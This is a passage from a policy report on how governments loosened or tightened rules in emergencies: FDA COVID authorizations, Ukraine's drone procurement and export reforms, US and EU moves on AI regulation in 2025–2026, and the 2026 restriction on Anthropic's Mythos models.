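|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | February 4, 2020 | December 26, 2026 | 6 years, 10 months |
| Respirators | March 2, 2020 | December 26, 2026 | 6 years, 9 months |
| Other medical devices | March 24, 2020 | December 26, 2026 | 6 years, 9 months |
| Drugs and biological products | March 27, 2020 | June 29, 2027 | 7 years, 3 months |

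Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the decision as proof that emergency powers are temporary, Respiratory Therapy reported. However, the FDA plans to use enforcement discretion for some devices after the deadline. According to its *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the agency does not intend to object if a company keeps distributing its device while waiting for a decision on ordinary approval or clearance, provided that the FDA accepted the application before the deadline.

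The vaccine authorizations ended sooner. The FDA revoked those for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on August 27, 2025, and Johnson & Johnson's had ended in 2023 at the company's request. The FDA's *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025) cites the availability of approved vaccines and widespread immunity, and states that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision. The approvals cover people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk, but not healthy young children, whom the authorizations had included. In August 2026 the FDA approved updated vaccines for the same broad groups, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*.

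Several drugs still depend on emergency authorizations in December 2026, as FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* shows. The antiviral pill Lagevrio has had one since December 2021 and has never received full US approval. Paxlovid, another antiviral, has had full approval for adults since 2023 but still relies on its authorization for patients aged 12 to 17.

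Authorizations from earlier scares have lasted even longer. A test for H7N9 bird flu was authorized in April 2013, three days after the declaration, and still is. In 2024 the health secretary broadened the finding behind that authorization to cover influenza viruses with pandemic potential. In August 2025 the department also allowed emergency authorization of animal drugs against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living flesh.

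## Ukraine's drone and defense technology rules since 2022

Russia's invasion threatened Ukraine's survival as a state, so the Ukrainian government had more reason to hurry than any other government described so far. Even so, it took 13 months to change the main rules that kept private companies from selling drones to the army, and it was still loosening some of them in November 2026.

### The rules in February 2022

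When Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, a drone had to go through a process called adoption into service before a company could sell it to Ukraine's armed forces. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this process, which usually took one to two years. The drone had to pass factory tests and then state trials before a military commission. It also needed an approval for operation and codification, which gives a product a NATO-style stock number and lists it as a military supply item.

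Getting a contract took another six to 12 months. The General Staff decided what the forces needed, and the defense ministry and 15 other agencies bought it under a central plan. About 95% of these purchases were classified. Officials chose suppliers for the classified purchases from a closed registry, and companies without connections often learned of them only afterwards.

The state also capped profits on classified contracts at 5% of the cost of components and 30% of the cost of services, and the ministry could lower the caps to 1% and 20%. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister who led the later reforms, said the old limits were 1% on foreign components and 30% on a company's own goods and services. At those rates, a company that put $800 of imported parts and $200 of its own work into a drone could make at most $68 in profit. Fedorov said the rule had pushed manufacturers to move abroad or manipulate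 documents, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian government facilitates mass drone production* (2023).

Importing military parts required a permit from the State Export Control Service, which could take several months, the news site Babel reported.

### The changes and their dates

| Date | Change | Full months since the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| February 14, 2023 | No permit needed to import drones and their parts | 11 |
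| March 24, 2023 | Faster admission of drones, 25% profit | 13 |
| July 21, 2023 | Simpler rules for making drone munitions | 16 |
| October 10, 2023 | More import exemptions, for munitions materials | 19 |
| December 24, 2024 | Lasting purchase procedure; military units can buy drones directly | 34 |
| March 2, 2026 | Simpler codification, no standard state quality checks for small drones | 48 |
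| July 1, 2026 | Faster export permits | 52 |
| November 25, 2026 | Codification of drones within 10 working days | 57 |

The government first eased import rules for the least dangerous goods. Its February 2023 resolution covered drones, robots, jammers and military software, but importers still needed permits for artillery, ammunition, tanks and other lethal goods, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Government simplifies imports of military goods* (2023). The government did not extend the change to materials for drone warheads and munitions until October.

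The most important change was the resolution of March 24, 2023, which set up a two-year experiment in buying Ukrainian drones and raised the permitted profit to 25%. If the 25% applied to the full cost, the company in the example above could earn $250 instead of $68. RBC-Ukraine (2023) reported that the time needed to admit a new drone fell from two years to between three and five weeks.

Ukraine saved most of the time by skipping steps. Under the wartime rules described by CSIS, a new system needs only approval for operation, which used to be the last step of adoption. This approval is valid only during the war. Officials expect every system to go through full adoption afterwards, so drones that soldiers have used for years may still have to pass the old trials.

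In April 2023 the government launched Brave1, a program led by the digital ministry. It tells companies what soldiers need, runs hackathons and technical challenges, and lets engineers bypass the General Staff's slow process for setting requirements. Ukraine has placed no restrictions on developing or deploying AI for defense. CSIS credits AI navigation and targeting software with raising the success rate of strikes by cheap drones from about 20% to as much as 70%.

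Ukraine's July 2023 experiment in munitions production set requirements for staff, buildings and storage but let manufacturers start without an environmental impact assessment, according to the Ministry of Strategic Industries of Ukraine's *The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine supported the deregulation of the ammunition* (2023). Germany had dropped the same assessment for its floating gas terminals a year earlier. Within about six months of the experiment's start in Ukraine, more than 10 manufacturers had registered and over 20 types of munition had entered service, the prime minister reported in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian government coordinates defence procurement through public electronic system* (2024).

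In December 2024 the government replaced the drone-buying experiment with a procedure it described as permanent. Commanders could now buy small drones and jammers without complicated approvals, or join contracts that the central agencies had already negotiated, The Kyiv Independent reported. But the procedure lasts only until martial law ends, as the anti-corruption group StateWatch explains in *Порівняльний аналіз порядку закупівлі безпілотних систем* (2026).

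According to StateWatch, the main procurement agency now has three working days to analyze an offer, and its board decides by the next working day. The agency must still check that a manufacturer can deliver.

### Why the main change took 13 months

On February 28, 2022, four days after the invasion began, the government also let agencies make defense purchases without the usual tender procedures. But private drone companies still had to get their products approved and accept the old profit caps.

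The cabinet could have made nearly all the later changes in 2022, because it made them by resolution, without a vote in parliament. Most of the 13-month delay was therefore probably recognition lag rather than legal procedure. By July 2022, when they began a public fundraising campaign to buy drones, officials had accepted that the army needed many more of them, but they did not start changing the rules for manufacturers until early 2023.

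Imports probably hid the problem, since 90% of the drones used by the armed forces still came from abroad in August 2023, according to RBC-Ukraine. Volunteers bought many civilian drones for military units, and border rules were the obvious obstacle. The government dropped a requirement for letters of guarantee and then, in February 2023, exempted private individuals as well as companies from import permits.

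Domestic manufacturers also had little influence in 2022, when there were only a handful of them, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*. The old procurement system had developed around Ukroboronprom, a conglomerate of state-owned factories. Private drone companies had existed since fighting began in the Donbas region in 2014, but their output was tiny, and nobody seems to have planned for a war in which they would be major suppliers. American officials, by contrast, had studied wartime purchasing for two decades before 1940.

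Under the old rules, the defense ministry had still received applications for 75 types of drone and signed 16 contracts with Ukrainian companies by the day of the March 2023 resolution, according to Ukrinform's *Government approves mass production of drones in Ukraine*. This activity may have made the problem look less urgent.

### Why reforms were still arriving in 2026

Some reforms were needed because earlier ones were temporary. The defense ministry acknowledged that the government had to renew the 2023 experiment every year, which made it hard for manufacturers to plan (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement*).

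Other rule changes repeated earlier promises. The March 2026 reform let companies codify a product without the state first confirming an urgent need for it (Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*). In November the prime minister announced that drone manufacturers would no longer have to wait for the military to establish a need for their model (Ukrinform's *Кабмін спростив кодифікацію нових зразків дронів, РЕБ та вибухових речовин*). Either the March text left part of the requirement in place or officials kept applying it. The November rules also bar officials from demanding extra documents for jammers that have passed joint trials, which suggests that officials had been demanding them.

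Authority over the industry is also divided. In September 2026, more than 400 defense firms asked the government for a single body with real power, and their council complained that half a dozen agencies shared the responsibility (Mukhina (2026), in *More than 400 defense firms ask Kyiv to create one state body*). With authority divided, a change by one institution can undo another's work. That same month, a change in how parliament clears the military budget froze payments for a program that lets units exchange confirmed strikes on Russian targets for new weapons (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's parliament changes how military budget is cleared*).

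Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that brigades ran their own workshops with drone developers, against the army's official research rules, because central research was too slow. In April 2026 the cabinet moved to permit this existing practice with a simplified procedure for buying innovative products. NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026), a notice from the state's corruption-prevention agency, states that the purpose was to end the "unsystematic and uncontrolled" arrival of such products at combat units.

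Removing one gate also leaves manufacturers facing the next. Codification allows a drone to enter the state purchasing system, but according to RBC-Ukraine's *Кодифікація не гарантує контракту* (2026), it guarantees neither an order nor money to pay for one.

### Exports

Ukraine made drones harder to sell abroad while making them easier to produce. Every export needed a permit, so officials could block sales without a formal ban by withholding permits. A law firm's summary published by Chambers describes the result as an effectively closed model. Every application went to a commission under the National Security and Defense Council, and the defense ministry could block a sale by declaring that it needed the goods.

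Ukraine had an obvious reason to keep weapons at home, but its export process also invited abuse. According to a separate Euromaidan Press (2025) investigation, the commission met about once every five months. A defense ministry source told the outlet that the export service was "highly bureaucratic, with high corruption risks," and a former economy ministry official said commission members could be offered bribes or demand them.

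The procedure of July 1, 2026 cut the maximum review from as long as 90 days to 30 and removed the commission from most cases. If another agency misses its deadline to comment, its silence counts as consent. The defense ministry can still claim goods for the army, but a state buyer must then sign a contract for them within 30 days. The faster route has strict conditions, which Chambers and Baker McKenzie describe:

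- The buyer's country must have a defense technology agreement with Ukraine, known as a "Drone Deal."
- The goods must not be on the defense ministry's list of critical items.
- A contract for finished products must be worth at least 15 million hryvnias, about $340,000.
- The exporter pays a fee of 20% of the value of finished products or 30% for components, with no provision for a refund if the state refuses the permit.

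Three months later, the new route had produced no permits, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). The commission had stopped work for more than a month over the summer, after a change of leadership at the council. That stoppage can explain at most part of the delay, because ordinary applications no longer go to the commission. The fee may also have deterred some companies.

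The first known permit to export finished combat drones came in early July 2026, through the old route. It let the company F-Drones fill an order for 2,000 drones for the US military, according to *Україна вперше офіційно дозволила експорт бойових дронів для армії США* (2026). The government could evidently approve exports quickly enough through the old route when it wanted to please the buyer, but the new route had not yet worked for anyone.

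### Growth in output and its causes

The number of drone companies in Ukraine, their output and state spending on drones all rose steeply after 2022. The company figures come from OSW, a Polish research institute, and the output figures from the Georgetown Security Studies Review.

| Year | New companies in the industry | Small drones made | State spending on drones, hryvnias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 41 | A few thousand (first-person-view drones only) | No comparable figure |
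| 2023 | 132 | 600,000 | About 20 billion (defense ministry plan) |
| 2024 | 183 | 2.2 million | 146 billion |
| 2025 | 107 (January to April) | No comparable figure | 178 billion |

The last two spending figures are StateWatch's totals for four state buyers, so the jump from 2023 is partly due to a difference in coverage. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky put production at 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The 10 million figure is a round number from a wartime leader and may not count the same types of drone as the earlier figures.

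Ukrainian companies made about 10% of the army's drones in August 2023 and about 90% by December 2024, with imports falling to a small share. The implementation lag of the March 2023 resolution was therefore between nine and 21 months, depending on whether it ended with the first large output or with the replacement of imports.

The effect of deregulation is clearest in the number of drone models. The defense ministry adopted 28 Ukrainian models between February 2022 and October 2023. In less than nine months of 2026 it codified 650, most of them Ukrainian, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026). The monthly rate was roughly 50 times as high, although adoption and codification differ slightly and many more companies were applying. The 2026 total includes 231 models controlled through fiber-optic cable,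 which Russian jamming cannot cut off. Under a two-year procedure, many of them would have been approved only after troops had switched to other technology.

The higher profit limit probably mattered too, because companies could reinvest the profit in production. According to OSW (2025), the industry earned a net profit of 4.6 billion hryvnias on revenue of about 44 billion in 2023, and 13.8 billion on up to 100 billion in 2024. Those margins, roughly 10% and 14%, are below the new limit but well above what a company assembling mostly imported parts could have earned under the old one.

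Money and demand explain more of the production volume than rule changes do. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. The ministry credited foreign support and the industry's growing capacity. No rule change in those months was nearly as important as the one in 2023. OSW likewise lists grants, state purchases and work with volunteers among the causes of earlier growth. Looser rules let private companies take government orders at a profit, and the size of those orders was then the main factor in how many drones they built.

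### Corruption, quality and other costs

A stricter purchasing rule took effect less than a month after the resolution that loosened the drone rules. In January 2023, journalists reported that the defense ministry was paying inflated prices for soldiers' food, and a deputy minister resigned. Parliament then required the military to publish unit prices for purchases other than weapons. The requirement took effect in the state's online system on April 23, according to the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Prozorro opens information on non-armed defense procurement* (2023).

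Drone purchases stayed mostly hidden. StateWatch found that agencies usually sign direct contracts, outside the procedures in the procurement laws, and that each agency writes its own internal rules. The state communications service, which spent 75 billion hryvnias on drones in 2024, would not tell StateWatch exactly how it decides what it needs because it classed that information as restricted.

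Watchdogs also objected in late 2024, when the cabinet took control of drone purchases away from Fedorov. Observers blamed a power struggle with the head of the president's office. When the cabinet approved the new purchase procedure that December, Defense Minister Rustem Umerov promised a "faster, more transparent, more efficient" process.

In August 2025 Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies accused a member of parliament, local officials and members of the National Guard of buying drones and jammers at inflated prices in return for kickbacks of up to 30% of the contract value. The case supports critics' concern about purchasing by many separate buyers with little public disclosure, but it does not prove that looser rules increased corruption. Government sources told CSIS that secret purchasing had been vulnerable to corruption long before 2022, while approval was still slow.

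In practice, the government has responded mainly by checking prices and adding competition. Since February 2024, drone manufacturers have had to lower their price calculations if their profit exceeds 25%. Babel reported that the state has also started buying some Ukrainian drones through bidding closed to the public.

Since March 2026 the state has been able to buy small drones without its standard quality checks, leaving the manufacturer to certify that the product is safe and performs as described. Dropping the checks may be less reckless than it sounds, because inspection had not been reliable. In April 2025 investigators detained managers of a munitions plant over about 120,000 defective mortar rounds, along with defense ministry representatives responsible for checking them. Soldiers also find out quickly whether a cheap drone works, though they may do so in combat.

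The import exemptions sped up drone assembly in 2023 but put Ukrainian parts makers at a disadvantage. Drone companies pay no customs duty or value-added tax on foreign parts, while Ukrainian manufacturers of the same parts pay tax, according to Militarnyi, a defense news site. The Snake Island Institute warns that the industry still depends on Chinese components, which Beijing could cut off through export licensing.

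## Loosening AI rules to compete with China, 2025 to 2026

Unlike Ukraine, which changed its drone rules under attack, the United States and the European Union were not at war when they loosened AI rules in 2025 and 2026. They acted largely because officials feared falling behind a rival, which for the United States was China. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, but Congress twice refused to override state AI laws, and the state laws on the most advanced models have survived. Colorado and the EU loosened rules that had not yet taken effect.

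### The argument from competition

If AI systems help build their successors, a lead of a few months can grow, and the country that holds it may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. A government that falls behind may never catch up, whereas it can correct light regulation by adding rules later. Supporters of this argument therefore only need to show that delay is harmful and hard to reverse, not that any single rule would lose the race.

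State laws add to the cost. The U.S. attorney general's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) quotes the president's complaint about "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes," which he considers hardest on start-ups. Unlike large developers, small ones can't hire lawyers to follow every state's laws. A company that sells one model nationwide will often build it to satisfy the strictest state, so a single legislature can in effect set the rule for the whole country.

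The argument seems strongest for rules on using AI. A country benefits from AI when hospitals, banks and factories use it, and licenses and approvals can prevent that however good the models are. Brett Shumate, who heads the Justice Department's Civil Division, made a similar point in April 2026, saying that success in the race depends on removing barriers to innovation and to adoption across sectors.

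### Executive rules

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The decision lag was a few hours if counted from his inauguration, or about six months if counted from the Republican platform of July 2024, which promised the repeal. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day Trump revoked the order. R1 alarmed American investors, but share prices didn't fall until a week later, so that shock cannot have prompted the repeal.

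Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179. It required agencies to find anything they had done under the old order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it. It also gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite the rules on how agencies use and buy AI.

The rules changed less than this speed suggests. Biden's order had required companies to report on their models but not to get permission to build or release them. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reporting regular but never finished it. The budget office issued its new rules for agencies on April 3, ten days late. They still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, and gave them a year to comply. The main gate in this area, on the government's own use of AI, therefore became looser but remained in place.

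Executive rules are also easy to replace. About 16 months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own on AI safety and cybersecurity.

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that Order 14179 had also required. The plan listed more than 90 federal actions, many of them on data centers, exports and government use of AI. It recommended that agencies steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules but not interfere with "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive. This was much more modest than the limit on state AI laws that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier.

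### Two failures in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by 215 to 214. One provision would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. Republican leaders used a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but such bills may contain only budget measures. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, which let states keep their AI laws if they gave up some of the funds.

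Whittaker, in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, calls preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal dispute on technology, with Republican-led states writing their own rules and their governors defending those rules against the White House. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties. Cruz agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, such as those protecting children, but she withdrew her support a day later. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost, so fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the margin suggests.

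House leaders tried again that November to pass preemption, this time through the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Trump publicly backed the idea. Congress had repeatedly renewed Medicare's telehealth waivers, which had few opponents, by attaching them to bills it had to pass. But preemption had many opponents, including some in the majority party, and leaders dropped it from the defense bill in early December.

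### Lawsuits and funding conditions

About a week later, on December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot override state laws by executive order, so the order used indirect methods. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make states that had them ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws, with exceptions for child safety and a few other subjects.

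The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, within the 30-day deadline. She gave it three grounds for challenging a state law: that it unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. In *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the law firm Baker Botts explains that quick results were unlikely because the Commerce Department first has to refer a law, the Justice Department has to sue, and a judge has to grant an injunction, which requires meeting a demanding standard.

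The Justice Department has gone to court over state AI laws at least twice since then. Both times it joined a case that Elon Musk's company xAI had already brought.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to prevent discrimination and make disclosures. xAI sued over the act on April 9, 2026. On April 24, 134 days after Trump's order, the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies guard against unintended differences between groups while exempting efforts to promote diversity. Trump's order had instead emphasized an argument about interstate commerce. The Justice Department's announcement did not mention the task force, and the Commerce Department's list had been due six weeks earlier. Axios'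 *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department did not immediately answer when asked whether the case was part of that process.

Colorado gave way quickly. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on an injunction. The company would request that injunction only after the state had finished writing its detailed rules. On May 14, 20 days after the federal intervention, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the act, which had been due to take effect on June 30 and will now never apply (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

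The lawsuit probably sped up a change that was already likely. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations and asked for revisions, and the legislature had postponed it once, from February to June 2026. Still, the state had good reason to settle the matter, because the law was about to take effect, the rulebook was unfinished and the state faced a federal lawsuit.

On August 1, 2026, Minnesota began enforcing a ban on services that let people "nudify" images, despite a lawsuit xAI had filed days earlier. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $500,000. *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban* (Gil, 2026) describes a filing in which the Justice Department warned states not to hinder national security during a "race with adversaries" but did not explicitly ask the judge to block the law. In early September the judge refused to block it, finding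 "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The race was a poor argument here because fake nude pictures have little to do with which country builds the strongest AI.

Informal pressure on friendly states may have achieved more than the lawsuits. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer quoted in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), says the administration helped kill bills in Republican-led Utah and Florida. A bill that dies this way leaves no court ruling and often little public record, so the total effect is hard to measure.

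The administration continued its campaign in July 2026 with a proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological. The proposal's main example was Colorado's act, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In November the Justice Department set up a separate task force to police AI misuse, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

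### State laws in December 2026

| State | Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Similar to the above, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
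| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Companies disclose automated decisions and offer some people a human review | Takes effect January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it |
| Minnesota | Nudification ban | Services may not let users create fake nude images | In force since August 1, 2026 |

The New York dates and duties come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

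All three state laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems, came after the Senate rejected the moratorium. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act later in the month that Trump issued his order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The threat to withhold broadband money did not stop these states. The federal campaign may even have encouraged some states to act before Congress could bar them from doing so.

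None of the three requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model, so they do not gate releases the way a license would. New York's bill came closest. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

Colorado's new law is narrower than the old one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. People can correct wrong data about themselves and in some cases ask a human to reconsider a decision. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools and does not let individuals sue.

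### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Order 14365 had required and asked Congress for a national standard that would override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, treats the framework and the Colorado case as parts of one policy.

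On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and set federal rules in return, including some for catastrophic risks. A Democrat could support the draft because it offered these federal rules, while the ten-year moratorium would only have removed state laws.

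Industry, civil society and labor groups all objected to the exchange, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

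On July 23 Obernolte, Rep. Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary by Trahan's office, says this preemption matches the areas the act would regulate.

The same bill would let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify its order, and could then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would thus remove some state rules while adding a federal gating rule that could take effect very quickly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the day the bill was introduced, when the House referred it to two committees.

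A Senate draft followed in September, but by then the elections were too close. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported mid-month that the chance to act before the vote was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick route to a law. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed in time was a weak one on electricity costs.

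A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress that month to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). The dispute had shifted from whether to have rules to what states should give up in exchange for them.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and to clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). Trahan's *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) argues that the party can't wait for the 2028 election to deliver such rules.

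Trump can veto these bills. The morning after the election, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) projected that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

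Hashim nevertheless expects a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, in the first months of 2027. He thinks AI companies will soften their opposition and that Trump, after a heavy defeat, might sign it. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, by contrast, thinks the same veto favors light regulation. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that Democrats could put AI rules into must-pass bills. Republican leaders tried to preempt state laws that way in 2025 and failed.

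Hashim's forecast seems too confident about timing, given how slowly Congress usually writes new regulatory regimes. But broad preemption without strong federal rules now looks very unlikely before 2029. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep varying even if a federal standard passes.

### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act contains a gating rule. Before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, it must show that the system meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. In most cases the company does this assessment itself. The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026.

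On July 3, 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. A European Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause. On November 19, the Commission proposed a pause as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the duties would have applied. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems such as hiring tools and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Without the August deadline, the negotiations could easily have taken longer. The German parliament had loosened its gas terminal rules within 14 days of receiving a bill, but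 the EU needed agreement between a parliament and 27 governments, and it faced no threat of a shortage that winter.

Competition was only part of the reason for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, so many would have had to prove compliance without knowing what was required. The amendment also added one restriction, a ban on nudification apps from December 2, 2026. Three weeks after the amendment entered into force, the US Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a similar ban in Minnesota.

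The EU and Colorado both postponed or replaced rules on important decisions about people shortly before the rules were due to apply and before the details were ready. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in place, as did California's SB 53. A rule seems easier to loosen before it takes effect, when nobody relies on it yet and companies can still avoid the cost of complying. The EU's postponed duties will take effect on fixed dates unless lawmakers act again, whereas Colorado would have to pass a new law to restore its old one.

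### China's rules and the cost of regulation

Chinese companies face more rules than people who cite competition with China often assume. Under China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The assessment standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, many of them political. By the end of 2024, the authorities had registered 302 services. A public chatbot in San Francisco does not have to pass a comparable government check. DeepSeek became a serious competitor under the Chinese rules.

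China has also loosened its rules to compete. Its April 2023 draft rules for generative AI covered more activities and included specific fines. The final version, published that July, dropped those fines and exempted research and services not offered to the public. This partly supports the American case for looser rules. China's rules mostly control what chatbots tell the public and do little to stop a laboratory from training a stronger model or a factory from using one. Chinese officials can also relax a rule without worrying that a court or a provincial legislature will stop them.

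The argument is weakest against the frontier laws. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, most of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Writing an incident report costs such a company very little compared with training a model. The supply of advanced chips, which US export controls restrict for China, probably affects the race far more. The leading American developers are mostly based in California, and they have kept releasing new models since SB 53 took effect, although nobody can know how fast they would have moved without it.

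The argument is more plausible for Colorado's original act and the EU's high-risk duties, because they covered ordinary banks, employers and software firms that had no compliance teams for AI. Even in these cases, its supporters have not produced a good estimate of how much the rules would have delayed adoption. A fair estimate would also count the benefits, since an employer may be more willing to buy a hiring tool that someone has checked for errors and bias.

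## The sudden restriction of frontier AI models in 2026

Competition with China had mostly pushed the Trump administration to loosen AI rules, but in June 2026 fear of hacking led it to impose a sudden restriction. A Commerce Department letter caused the AI company Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for all users worldwide, and the department withdrew the restriction 18 days later. Congress did not vote on either step, and no agency sought public comment.

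### From Mythos to a voluntary review

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. The company reported finding flaws in all operating systems and web browsers, as Forrest (2026) recounts in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*. Anthropic kept the model from the public and, through a program called Project Glasswing, gave it to about 20 organizations, and later about 150, so that they could repair their own systems first. No law required the program.

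The White House then considered having the government review such models before release. It pulled a draft order on May 21 and issued a final one on June 2, 56 days after the Mythos announcement. Lobbying reportedly cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that industry representatives had argued a longer period would slow product releases.

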